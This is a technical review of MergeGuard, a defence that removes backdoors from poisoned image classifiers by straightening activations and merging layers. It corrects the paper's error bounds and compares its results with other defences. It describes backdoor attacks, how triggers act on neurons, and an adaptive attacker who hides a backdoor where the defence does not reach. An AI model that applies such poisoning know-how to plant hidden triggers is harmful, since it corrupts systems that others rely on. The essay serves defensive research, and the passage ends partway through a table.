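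These multimodal failures concern plain fine-tuning and pruning, so they aren't evidence against FT-SAM or FST, which were designed to fix the weaknesses of plain fine-tuning. But success on image classifiers doesn't automatically carry over to other models, and *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that most general post-training defences come from work on such classifiers. FST depends on a small final classifier that the defender can discard and relearn from a few labelled images. A text-generating model's output layer covers its whole vocabulary, and a few dozen examples are probably too few to relearn it.

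## How merging adjacent layers inside one network works

Like FT-SAM, layer merging is meant to overcome the small gradients that limit plain fine-tuning, but it does so by changing the network's structure. In MergeGuard, the method of Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, the defender makes the activation function between two layers linear, then merges the layers.

### From two layers to one

Two fully connected layers with nothing between them are equivalent to a single layer:

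$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)x+(W_2b_1+b_2)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases. In a real network, an activation function such as ReLU comes between the layers and turns negative values into zero, so the equation no longer holds. MergeGuard replaces ReLU with a parametric version, which acts on each hidden value $z$:

$$\mathrm{PReLU}_\alpha(z)=\max(0,z)+\alpha\min(0,z)$$

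At $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary ReLU, and at $\alpha=1$ every value passes through unchanged. The defender proceeds in four steps:

1. Choose the pairs of layers to merge. In their tests, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues chose the last three layers of a PreAct-ResNet18 and the last four of ViT-Base, a vision transformer with twelve blocks.
2. Replace the activation function in each pair with the parametric version.
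3. Fine-tune the weights $w$ and the slopes $\alpha_l$ together on clean data, with a penalty on slopes that differ from 1:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L(w,\alpha)+\lambda\sum_l(1-\alpha_l)^2$$

4. When a slope is close enough to 1, replace its pair with a single layer that has weights $W_2W_1$ and bias $W_2b_1+b_2$.

In the tests, $\lambda$ was 1 and the third step took 20 epochs.

The penalty doesn't guarantee that a slope will reach 1. Its pull on $\alpha$ is $2\lambda(1-\alpha)$, which fades as $\alpha$ approaches 1. If the clean task needs the bend in the activation function, raising $\alpha$ also raises the classification loss, and the slope settles where the two effects balance:

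$$1-\alpha=\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha}$$

Vision transformers usually have a smoother activation function, GELU, which multiplies $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The version in MergeGuard is

$$\mathrm{GELU}^{\alpha}(z)=z\big(\Phi(z)+\alpha(1-\Phi(z))\big)=\alpha z+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{GELU}(z)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted mean of the original activation (GELU) and a straight line. PReLU has the same form, with ReLU in place of GELU.

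### Its origin in network compression

This technique comes from *Layer Folding* (Ben Dror, Raviv and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the trainable mean of activation and identity to shorten networks for devices with little computing power. The paper penalised $1-\alpha^p$, usually with $p=2$. With that value, the penalty pushes the slope $\alpha$ towards 1 with strength $2\alpha$, which is zero at $\alpha=0$ and greatest at $\alpha=1$, the reverse of MergeGuard's. Ben Dror, Raviv and colleagues chose this penalty because a slope just short of 1 still causes an error when the layers are merged, while a slope near 0 belongs to a pair that won't be merged. In their networks, the slopes ended up near 0 or near 1.

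Their results also explain why a defender might hope to merge layers without losing much accuracy. ResNets with 20 to 56 layers, and two VGG networks, kept most of their CIFAR-10 accuracy until only about eight nonlinear layers remained. For CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the number was about ten. *DepthShrinker* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method but learned a mask that keeps a fixed number of activation functions and removes the rest.

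MergeGuard's direct predecessor is *LayerCollapse* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Shariff and Koushanfar, 2023), a compression method by two of MergeGuard's three authors and a colleague. *LayerCollapse* uses the same $(1-\alpha)^2$ penalty and merges one pair of layers at a time, starting with the last pair. Two merges in ViT-Base lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, from 81.4% to 80.3%. Four merges in BERT-base lowered its average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 81.9 to 80.8.

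They also argued that straighter activations can reduce overfitting. In a small demonstration, they fitted a two-layer network to noisy samples from a cubic curve. With ordinary ReLU, the network followed the noise. With a slope of 0.8 it came close to the true curve, and with a slope of 0.98 it was too simple to fit the curve. A backdoor differs from this noise because the link between its trigger and label is simple and very regular.

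### The error from merging too early

If $\alpha$ is below 1 when the defender merges a pair, the new layer gives a slightly different output. Let $Y_\alpha$ be the output of the pair and $Y_{\text{linear}}$ the output of the merged layer. Any number $z$ equals $\max(0,z)+\min(0,z)$, so subtracting one output from the other leaves only the negative hidden values:

$$Y_{\text{linear}}-Y_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,W_2\min(0,\,W_1x+b_1)$$

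This is exact. Both the LayerCollapse and MergeGuard papers give a bound on its size instead. They state that, with probability above $1-\delta$,

$$|Y_{\text{linear}}-Y_\alpha|^2\le C(1-\alpha)^2,\qquad C=\sigma_{\max}(W_2W_1)^2\,r_\delta^2+|W_2b_1|^2$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, and $r_\delta$ is a length that the input exceeds with probability at most $\delta$.

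A very small network shows that this bound is wrong. Take one input, two hidden values and one output, with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_1=b_2=0$$

The hidden values are $x$ and $-x$, so with ordinary ReLU the network outputs $|x|$. But $W_2W_1=1-1=0$, so the merged layer outputs 0 for every input, and $C$ is also 0. The bound therefore implies that merging causes no error at any slope, but the exact formula gives an error of size $(1-\alpha)|x|$.

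The proof in the appendix to *LayerCollapse* assumes that the hidden values are either all positive or all negative. In this example, one is positive and the other is negative whenever $x$ is not zero. A later step replaces $|a+b|^2$ with $|a|^2+|b|^2$, which is too small when $a$ and $b$ point in the same direction.

Treating the two matrices separately fixes both mistakes. Setting some entries of a vector to zero cannot make it longer, so $|\min(0,W_1x+b_1)|\le|W_1x+b_1|$, and therefore

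$$|Y_{\text{linear}}-Y_\alpha|^2\le(1-\alpha)^2\,\sigma_{\max}(W_2)^2\big(\sigma_{\max}(W_1)|x|+|b_1|\big)^2$$

Replacing $|x|$ with $r_\delta$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example, both matrices have $\sigma_{\max}=\sqrt2$, so the corrected bound is $2(1-\alpha)|x|$, twice the true error. The same bound holds for GELU because $z(1-\Phi(z))$, which replaces $\min(0,z)$ in the exact formula, is never larger than $z$ in absolute value.

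The mistake doesn't undermine the method, since the corrected error still shrinks in proportion to $(1-\alpha)^2$ when the weights are fixed. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and the bound grows with them, so a slope near 1 doesn't by itself make the error small. A defender can check the error by comparing the network's outputs on clean examples before and after the merge.

### How much smaller the network becomes

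Each block of ViT-Base contains a pair of fully connected layers that expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and reduces them to 768 again. With biases, the pair has

$$2\times768\times3072+3072+768=4{,}722{,}432$$

parameters, or 4.72 million. The merged layer goes straight from 768 numbers to 768 and has $768^2+768=590{,}592$ parameters, or 0.59 million. Each merge therefore saves 4.13 million. BERT-base has pairs of the same size, so the reported sizes of three merged models can be compared with this figure.

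| Model and method | Pairs merged, as reported | Parameters before (millions) | Reported after | Calculated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, LayerCollapse | 2 | 86.57 | 78.30 | 78.31 |
| BERT-base, LayerCollapse | 4 | 109.1 | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| ViT-Base, MergeGuard | 4 | 85.8 | 73.4 | 69.3 |

The two LayerCollapse models match the calculation, but the MergeGuard model does not. Its reported size matches three merges, since $85.8-3\times4.13=73.4$. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues report a 14% saving in computation, which also suggests three merges. In the LayerCollapse test, each merge removed about 0.81 billion of ViT-Base's 16.85 billion multiply-and-add operations, so three merges would save 14% and four would save 19%. Either they merged three pairs, or they straightened four and merged only three.

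Merging saves parameters here because the hidden layer is wide. With $n_{\text{in}}$, $n_{\text{hidden}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ for the three widths, and ignoring biases, the share of parameters saved is

$$1-\frac{n_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{hidden}}(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})}$$

which is 87.5% for this pair. If the hidden layer had fewer than 384 values, the merged layer would be larger than the original two.

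In convolutional networks, merging usually produces a larger layer. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. Two 3×3 convolutions in a row cover a 5×5 area, so the merged layer needs a 5×5 kernel. If all the layers have $c$ channels, the original pair has $2\times9c^2=18c^2$ weights and the merged layer has $25c^2$, which is 39% more. For a pair with 512 channels, as at the end of a ResNet18, the number of weights grows from 4.7 to 6.6 million.

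The formula for convolutions in both papers wrongly divides the original size by the merged size, although the formula for fully connected layers correctly divides the merged size by the original. For this pair, the convolution formula gives $1-18/25=0.28$, a saving of 28%, when the correct value is $1-25/18=-0.39$, an increase of 39%. The text of both papers warns that merging can enlarge a ResNet, so the error seems to be confined to the formula.

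Padding also makes a merged kernel's results differ from the original pair's along the edge. Convolutions usually add zeros around their input so that the output keeps its size. In the original pair, the second convolution reads zeros beyond the edge of the first one's output, but a merged kernel computes values for those positions from the nearby part of the image. Shulzhenko, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026) note in *From Deep to Shallow* that nobody has a general formula for merging when the second convolution has padding. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of PreAct-ResNet18, the last feature maps are only 4×4, so 12 of their 16 positions lie on the edge.

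Shulzhenko and colleagues therefore train a new 3×3 layer to replace the pair. They keep the other layers fixed and train the new one to reproduce both the unmerged network's outputs and the correct labels. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 where exact merging was possible, accuracy was 91.61% with the exact 5×5 layers and 91.28% with the trained 3×3 layers. In another test, with four merged blocks, the 5×5 layers made the network 3.2 milliseconds slower on a Raspberry Pi 5, while the 3×3 layers made it 10.4 milliseconds faster.

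### Which step removes the backdoor

Merging multiplies the weights of two layers together and keeps the product, whereas pruning discards weights. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues' description of MergeGuard as removing the layers that contain backdoor-related neurons is therefore misleading. At $\alpha=1$, the new layer gives the same output as the old pair for every input, with or without a trigger, so neither the ASR nor the clean accuracy can change. If $\alpha$ is slightly below 1, the outputs change a little, but the change does not specifically target the trigger.

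Padded convolutions are an exception because the merged layer only approximates the original layers. A replacement layer trained on clean images might lose part of the response to the trigger, though Shulzhenko and colleagues studied compression and did not test for backdoors. In the vision transformer, any backdoor removal must happen earlier, when the defender makes the activations linear and fine-tunes the network.

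Straightening alone does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Suppose $s$ measures how strongly the trigger appears in an image, with $s=0$ for clean images and $s=1$ for triggered ones, and a neuron adds $v\cdot\max(0,\,s-0.5)$ to the target class's score, with $v>0$. The neuron then adds nothing for clean images and $0.5v$ for triggered ones. With $\alpha=1$ it adds $v(s-0.5)$, which is $-0.5v$ for clean images and $0.5v$ for triggered ones. This doubles the gap between them, and fine-tuning can cancel the constant $-0.5v$ by adjusting a bias. A backdoor that depends on a more complicated combination of features might not survive, since a linear layer cannot compute such a combination. But MergeGuard leaves the activations in the earlier blocks of ViT-Base unchanged, and the attention layers stay nonlinear throughout.

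Something similar happens in real networks. In *Training with More Confidence* (2022), Wang, Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a method that confines the backdoor to known neurons. Triggered images pushed the inputs of those neurons above zero, where ReLU is already linear. Clean images did not, and in a benign network neither kind of image did. For a triggered image that makes every hidden value positive, $\min(0,W_1x+b_1)$ is zero, so changing $\alpha$ has no effect on that image.

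Wang, Ding and colleagues concluded that backdoors make layers more linear, and their defence tries to do the opposite of MergeGuard. During the original training, it resets neurons that behave too linearly and removes suspicious training examples. Its success makes it hard to assume that a more linear network is safer, but doesn't prove that making activations more linear is harmful, because resetting neurons and removing poisoned data could help for other reasons.

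More plausibly, straightening makes fine-tuning more effective. The penalty contains only the slopes, so it does not move the weights directly. But as the slopes rise, the network's outputs on clean images change and its classification loss goes up, which produces larger gradients for the weights. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues give much the same explanation. FT-SAM and pruning may work similarly.

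Straightening with a positive slope $\alpha$ also makes a dormant neuron output $\alpha$ times its negative input instead of zero, so both its incoming and outgoing weights can receive gradients from clean examples. Fine-tuning can then change a backdoor that it couldn't reach before, though nothing specifically trains those weights to ignore the trigger. The effect is probably weaker in a transformer with GELU, where strongly negative inputs already give small gradients instead of none.

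The MergeGuard experiments don't separate these explanations. A suitable test would fine-tune two copies of the same network with the same learning rate and number of steps, allow the slopes to rise in only one, and measure the ASR of both before any merge. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 without fine-tuning would show the effect of straightening alone. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues compare MergeGuard with plain fine-tuning, but for each method they chose the learning rate that lowered the ASR most, so a difference in results could come partly from the size of the updates.

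### Whether backdoors sit in the last layers

MergeGuard linearizes only the last few layers, on the presumption that the backdoor is there. It cites *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021), which presents a way to detect backdoors from the weights of the final linear classifier.

The reasoning behind that detector concerns how training changes the classifier. Let $W_i$ be the classifier's weights for class $i$, $z$ the features of an image, $y_i$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ the predicted probability. Each training step makes the update

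$$W_i\leftarrow W_i+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y_i-\hat y_i)\,z\big]$$

so only images with label $i$ add a positive multiple of their features to $W_i$. For most classes, those images all show the same kind of object. The target class also receives poisoned images from every other class. If the features come from a ReLU, they are never negative, and the target class should end up with an unusually high average weight.

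The detector takes each class's average weight and divides the gap between the two highest averages by the range from lowest to highest. Fields and colleagues tested it on 174 backdoored and 502 benign image classifiers. For small coloured patches, the detector missed 2% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the benign ones at a threshold of 0.38.

These results show that a backdoor often leaves a trace in the classifier, but not that the network recognises the trigger there. In the argument, a triggered image's features are $z+\Delta_x$, where $\Delta_x is the change that the trigger causes before the image reaches the classifier. If the earlier layers ignored the trigger, $\Delta_x$ would be zero and no setting of the classifier could restore the backdoor. In linear-probing tests by Min and colleagues, retraining only the classifier did not remove the backdoors, which is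 consistent with this.

MergeGuard also does not merge the vision transformer's classifier. It merges pairs of layers inside the blocks before the classifier, and the detector does not examine those layers' weights. The argument about positive features does not apply to ViT-Base either, because its final features come from a normalisation step and can be negative. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the same condition and limits the result to universal triggers, which work on inputs of any class.

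Even the trace in the classifier does not always appear. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for it in models that detect defective or duplicated code, with inserted dead code as the trigger. When the attacker had fine-tuned all of a model's weights, the classifier weights for the target class showed no shift relative to those for the other class.

Late layers may still contribute to a backdoor, since they carry the response to the trigger to the classifier. There is also a simpler reason to merge them: in *LayerCollapse*, before working on backdoors, the same group started with the last layers because they considered these more suitable for compression. Ben Dror and colleagues, however, found that the removable activations in their convolutional networks were not concentrated at either end. A direct test of the premise would be to straighten the first four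 blocks of a backdoored transformer and compare the result with straightening the last four. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues did not make this comparison and left the choice of layers to future work.

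## Layer merging and fine-tuning in the same test

The MergeGuard paper seems to contain the only published comparison of layer merging with fine-tuning as backdoor defences. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues applied five defences to the same backdoored networks with the same clean data, so differences in outcome come from the defences and their settings.

They trained a PreAct-ResNet18 and a ViT-B/16 (the ViT-Base of the previous section) on CIFAR-10 and planted five backdoors in each: TrojanNN, WaNet, BadNets, Blended and SIG. The poisoning rate was 10% and the target was class 0. The attack settings came from a public library of attacks and defences that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *BackdoorBench*. Each defence used 5% of the clean data and 20 epochs of training in batches of 128. They compared layer merging with plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, FT-SAM and Neural Cleanse.

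### How Neural Cleanse works

Neural Cleanse tries to find the trigger before it repairs the network. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls it the first defence based on trigger reconstruction. It assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. Getting a benign network to classify every picture as an aeroplane normally takes large changes to the pictures, but a small sticker is enough if an attacker has made "aeroplane" the target.

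Wang and colleagues treat each class $t$ in turn as a possible target and search for the smallest patch that sends clean images to it:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the patched images land in class $t$, and the second when the mask $m$ covers little of the image. During the search, $\lambda$ changes so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the clean images. The defender then compares the mask sizes $s_t=\|m_t\|_1$ across classes:

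$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{MAD}(s)}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. A class counts as a backdoor target if its mask is unusually small and $a_t$ is above 2.

To repair the network, the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the network on them. The network misclassifies these images with high confidence, so training produces larger gradients than plain fine-tuning does, and these gradients change how the network responds to the trigger.

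Wang and colleagues tested the value of the reconstructed trigger by training six backdoored networks with and without it. The training lasted one epoch and in most cases used 10% of the original training data. With the trigger on a fifth of those images, the ASR fell to between 0% and 6.7%. Without the trigger, the ASR fell to 10.9% and 0% in the two TrojanNN networks but stayed above 93% in all four networks with BadNets backdoors.

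Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues describe the version of Neural Cleanse that prunes the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. According to Wu and colleagues, the version in BackdoorBench fine-tunes the network. The MergeGuard code builds on BackdoorBench, so the test probably used fine-tuning.

### Results on the convolutional network

Each cell gives the ASR first and the clean accuracy second, in per cent.

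| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | FT-SAM | Neural Cleanse | Layer merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | 100.0 / 90.9 | 15.2 / 88.2 | 98.4 / 91.9 | 1.4 / 91.5 | 1.2 / 90.4 | 3.9 / 89.1 |
| WaNet | 97.4 / 87.4 | 6.3 / 87.9 | 6.7 / 91.4 | 4.1 / 91.4 | 97.4 / 87.4 | 1.5 / 90.2 |
| BadNets | 94.0 / 90.4 | 1.0 / 85.6 | 3.8 / 91.9 | 1.7 / 91.3 | 0.9 / 91.5 | 11.4 / 93.5 |
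| Blended | 99.7 / 91.1 | 8.7 / 88.0 | 58.5 / 92.1 | 9.8 / 91.0 | 2.1 / 89.5 | 3.7 / 88.2 |
| SIG | 97.5 / 82.5 | 5.4 / 88.0 | 1.3 / 89.6 | 0.1 / 90.1 | 97.5 / 82.5 | 0.1 / 88.3 |
| Mean | 97.7 / 88.5 | 7.3 / 87.6 | 33.8 / 91.4 | 3.4 / 91.1 | 39.8 / 88.3 | 4.1 / 89.9 |

On the ResNet, layer merging did better than plain fine-tuning on both measures, and FT-SAM did slightly better still. Layer merging left a lower ASR than plain fine-tuning on four of the five attacks, and a lower ASR than FT-SAM on WaNet and Blended.

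Layer merging had its worst result on BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the five attacks. It left an ASR of 11.4%, while the other four defences all brought the ASR below 4%. Wu and colleagues found that most defences in their benchmark remove BadNets easily. Without BadNets, the mean ASR would be 2.3% for layer merging and 3.8% for FT-SAM.

The mean for Neural Cleanse combines two different outcomes. Against WaNet and SIG, the defence left accuracy and ASR exactly unchanged, presumably because its search flagged no class and so no repair took place. Zhu and colleagues saw the same thing with both attacks on the same architecture. Against the other three backdoors, Neural Cleanse left a mean ASR of 1.4%, the lowest of any defence.

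### Results on the vision transformer

| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | FT-SAM | Neural Cleanse | Layer merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | 100.0 / 98.0 | 100.0 / 96.0 | 100.0 / 96.9 | 100.0 / 97.3 | 0.7 / 97.1 | 7.4 / 92.7 |
| WaNet | 84.7 / 94.5 | 0.7 / 94.6 | 0.3 / 97.5 | 27.7 / 94.1 | 0.2 / 97.1 | 1.6 / 94.1 |
| BadNets | 93.4 / 95.9 | 27.7 / 94.1 | 65.5 / 97.1 | 89.1 / 97.2 | 0.3 / 96.8 | 11.4 / 93.6 |
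| Blended | 100.0 / 98.2 | 17.0 / 94.4 | 5.3 / 31.6 | 99.7 / 98.1 | 47.0 / 96.9 | 3.7 / 92.7 |
| SIG | 89.4 / 86.8 | 35.9 / 94.6 | 87.9 / 96.0 | 93.1 / 95.0 | 81.0 / 96.3 | 2.0 / 92.9 |
| Mean | 93.5 / 94.7 | 36.3 / 94.7 | 51.8 / 83.8 | 81.9 / 96.4 | 25.8 / 96.8 | 5.2 / 93.2 |

This table is the main evidence for layer merging. Layer merging's mean ASR is about a fifth of the next-lowest mean, and its highest ASR is 11.4%, while every other defence left at least one backdoor with an ASR above 80%. This consistency matters to a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect.

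The defences differ most against TrojanNN. Plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and FT-SAM all left its ASR at 100%, while layer merging reduced it to 7.4% and Neural Cleanse to 0.7%. Wang and colleagues found the reverse on face-recognition networks, where clean fine-tuning removed TrojanNN but not BadNets. They suggested that TrojanNN depends on a few specific neurons that clean training easily resets, but that explanation doesn't seem to apply to the vision transformer.

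Against WaNet, by contrast, plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse each left a lower ASR and a higher clean accuracy than layer merging did.

Neural Cleanse beat layer merging on TrojanNN, WaNet and BadNets, with an ASR below 1% and clean accuracy three to four points higher. It failed on Blended and SIG, where layer merging left the lowest ASR of the five defences. Both triggers cover the whole image. *Narcissus* (2022), which presents an attack with unchanged labels, points out that Neural Cleanse's search assumes a localised trigger. In Wang and colleagues' own tests of Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits, which also have ten classes, it detected only triggers covering up to 18% of the image.

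Trigger size can't be the full explanation, though. WaNet also distorts the whole image, and Neural Cleanse removed it from the vision transformer but not from the ResNet. With SIG, the search probably also found a pattern with little connection to the attacker's signal, since accuracy rose from 86.8% to 96.3%, which shows some repair, but the ASR stayed at 81.0%.

FT-SAM was the best defence on the ResNet by mean ASR and the worst on the vision transformer, where it did much worse than plain fine-tuning. Its settings may be part of the reason. Zhu and colleagues call $\rho$, the limit on the temporary weight change, FT-SAM's most important setting, and report that a small value may fail to remove complex backdoors. They used $\rho=2$ for CIFAR-10 and 8 for two other datasets, all on a ResNet. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues mention searching only over learning rates, so $\rho$ may have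 been too small for the transformer. But a simplified FT-SAM also did badly on the Swin transformer in Min and colleagues' tests, so the method itself may be weak on transformers.

Like FT-SAM, I-BAU works on convolutional networks but less well on transformers. In *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024), BadNets still had an ASR of 91.8% on a CIFAR-10 vision transformer after I-BAU, although I-BAU reduced the ASR of SIG to 9.2%.

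### What layer merging costs in accuracy

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues describe the effect of layer merging on accuracy as negligible. On the vision transformer, mean clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but the changes for individual attacks were much larger:

- TrojanNN: down 5.3 points
- WaNet: down 0.3 points
- BadNets: down 2.3 points
- Blended: down 5.5 points
- SIG: up 6.1 points

The network with the Blended backdoor misclassified 184 of the 10,000 clean test images before the repair and 729 afterwards. The average loss of accuracy, excluding SIG, is 3.4 points.

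The gain on SIG is weak evidence about how well layer merging works, because the attack itself had damaged the network. SIG keeps the labels correct, so the attacker can poison only images of the target class, which make up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10's training set. A poisoning rate of 10% therefore puts the signal on every training image of that class. If the network then fails to recognise most clean test images of the class, it loses up to ten points of accuracy, which is roughly how much less accurate the SIG networks are than the others. This explanation is an inference from the numbers.

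Any training on clean data can repair such damage, since the defender's 2,500 images should include about 250 clean ones from the target class. All five defences raised the transformer's accuracy on SIG by 6.1 to 9.5 points, and layer merging raised it least.

Weak starting networks also distort the accuracy figures for WaNet. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, traced the low accuracy of BackdoorBench's WaNet networks to a setting in its configuration file. The learning rate should fall during training, but the first reduction comes only at epoch 100, when training ends. Correcting the schedule raised the accuracy of nearly unpoisoned ResNets from 91.5% to 94.2%. Fine-tuning defences then lowered accuracy instead of appearing to raise it. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues used BackdoorBench's settings, and their WaNet ResNet started at 87.4%. Its rise to 90.2% after layer merging may therefore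 come partly from completing its training.

Xu and colleagues propose a control for this problem. The experimenter trains a second network in the same way but with almost no poisoned images, applies the same defence to it, and measures how much accuracy it loses. In their tests with BadNets settings, plain fine-tuning lowered the second network's accuracy by 0.13 points and I-BAU lowered it by 5.70. The MergeGuard experiments did not include this control.

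The results still allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy each defence loses. Layer merging left all five vision transformers with accuracies between 92.7% and 94.1%, although they had started between 86.8% and 98.2%. A benign ViT-B/16 in BackdoorBench reaches 96.56%, and two of the backdoored transformers in the MergeGuard test started at about 98%. Compared with these figures, layer merging lowers accuracy by three to five points, and plain fine-tuning by two to three.

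### Learning rates that a defender could not choose

To compare the methods fairly, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues chose each defence's learning rate by its effect on the ASR, but a real defender has no trigger and so cannot measure the ASR. Choosing by clean accuracy instead would tend to favour settings that change the model little, which are also the most likely to leave a backdoor in place. The ASRs in both tables are therefore lower than a defender should expect.

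Plain fine-tuning gave very different results in the MergeGuard test than in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, which used the same dataset, architecture, poisoning rate and share of clean data. On the Blended backdoor, Zhu and colleagues measured an ASR of 82.2% and an accuracy of 92.5% after fine-tuning for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. In the MergeGuard test, ASR was 8.7% and accuracy was 88.0% after 20 epochs. Learning rate may explain the difference, since a higher rate would lower both ASR and accuracy.

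Fine-pruning differs in the opposite direction, leaving an ASR on Blended of 8.3% in Zhu and colleagues' test and 58.5% in this one, with accuracy near 92% in both. Because results vary this much between laboratories, the 0.7-point gap between FT-SAM and layer merging on the ResNet is too small to rank the two methods.

Selecting by ASR can also understate the accuracy lost to a defence. BackdoorBench sets the pruning threshold of a defence called ANP by ASR. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't use the ASR, the accuracy that a nearly unpoisoned network lost under ANP rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points. Nobody has made the same check for layer merging. Such a rule could raise or lower the merged network's accuracy, because a search based only on the ASR will accept a large loss of accuracy for a slightly lower ASR.

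Biased selection of settings is a common problem in this field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They list this bias among the main faults in how researchers evaluate defences.

### Two suspicious pairs of numbers

The vision transformer table lists an accuracy of 94.11% and an ASR of 27.69% for both plain fine-tuning on BadNets and FT-SAM on WaNet. Different defences against different attacks are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both measures, so at least one pair is probably a copying error.

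The error would not change the overall order of the methods on the transformer. Whatever the true ASRs on BadNets, the mean ASR would lie between 30.7% and 50.7% for plain fine-tuning and between 76.4% and 96.4% for FT-SAM, both far above layer merging's 5.2%. The comparison on BadNets alone is less certain, since the 27.7% for plain fine-tuning may come from another experiment.

Layer merging's BadNets results are also oddly similar on the two networks. The ResNet has an accuracy of 93.50% and an ASR of 11.37%, and the vision transformer has 93.55% and 11.38%. An accuracy of 93.5% is normal for the transformer but unusually high for the ResNet, which had between 88.2% and 90.2% after layer merging on the other four attacks. The similarity may be a coincidence, but if the ResNet entry is wrong, the order of the two best fine-tuning methods on that network is uncertain, because layer merging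 would have the lower mean ASR if its BadNets ASR were below 7.7%.

### What the experiment leaves untested

The tables give one number for each combination of attack and defence, without error bars. Repeated runs matter because fine-tuning can be very sensitive to details of the set-up. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned networks with BadNets backdoors in two set-ups. In BackdoorBench's pipeline, the ASR fell to 5% or less in all eleven runs. In their own set-up, with a ResNet-18 and 5% poisoning, it did so in only one of eight runs, and the average ASR was 37%.

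The poisoning rate of 10% also favours fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found that defences based on fine-tuning often leave a higher ASR when the attacker poisons 5% of the data than when the attacker poisons 10%. Before the repair, their network with 5% poisoning already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% at 10%, so it had less to learn from them. Straightening the activations raises the loss on clean data, so it might help most when the network already fits the clean images this well, but the MergeGuard test doesn't include that case. Very low rates may not work on every transformer, though. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a BadNets attack with 1% poisoning failed to implant a backdoor in two smaller vision transformers.

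CIFAR-10 is a common test dataset. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences were evaluated on it or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The choice of dataset probably matters more than usual for layer merging. Ben Dror and colleagues needed more nonlinear layers to keep a network's accuracy on 100 classes than on ten, so making four blocks of a transformer linear could reduce accuracy more on a harder task.

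The test also doesn't include an attacker who anticipates the defence. Such an attacker could freeze the transformer's last four blocks and train the backdoor into the earlier ones, whose activations MergeGuard doesn't straighten. Abad and colleagues report that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know how those defences work.

The contribution of straightening remains uncertain because there was no control that fine-tuned at the same learning rate but left the activations alone. On TrojanNN in the transformer, the drop from 100% to 7.4% is hard to attribute to learning rates alone, because plain fine-tuning had its own learning-rate search and still failed completely. On the ResNet, the learning rate could account for much of the difference between plain fine-tuning, which left 7.3% on average, and layer merging, which left 4.1%.

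### Running time

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues report that, for the vision transformer on one A6000 GPU, layer merging ran 3.0 times as fast as FT-SAM, 10.6 times as fast as fine-pruning and 17.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse. They do not claim a speed-up over plain fine-tuning, and none would be expected during the repair, since both methods train for 20 epochs and layer merging has a few extra slopes to learn. The merged network saves time afterwards because it needs less computation for each image.

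The time gap with Neural Cleanse should widen on tasks with more classes, because Neural Cleanse repeats its search for each class. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours. For CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, a defender might well accept the extra time for better results on three of the five attacks.

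### Later evidence on vision transformers

No independent replication of the MergeGuard test appears to have been published. A search for one may turn up *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025), but that paper uses the name for an unrelated method, which makes a model's weights perform badly when someone else combines them with another model's.

A newer attack, from *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), supports the claim that plain fine-tuning is unreliable on vision transformers. The attack plants a backdoor by changing only a network's fully connected layers. The defender then fine-tunes those layers for 20 epochs on a clean set about 1% the size of the training data.

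| Dataset | Vision transformer, ASR before | After | ResNet-18, ASR before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
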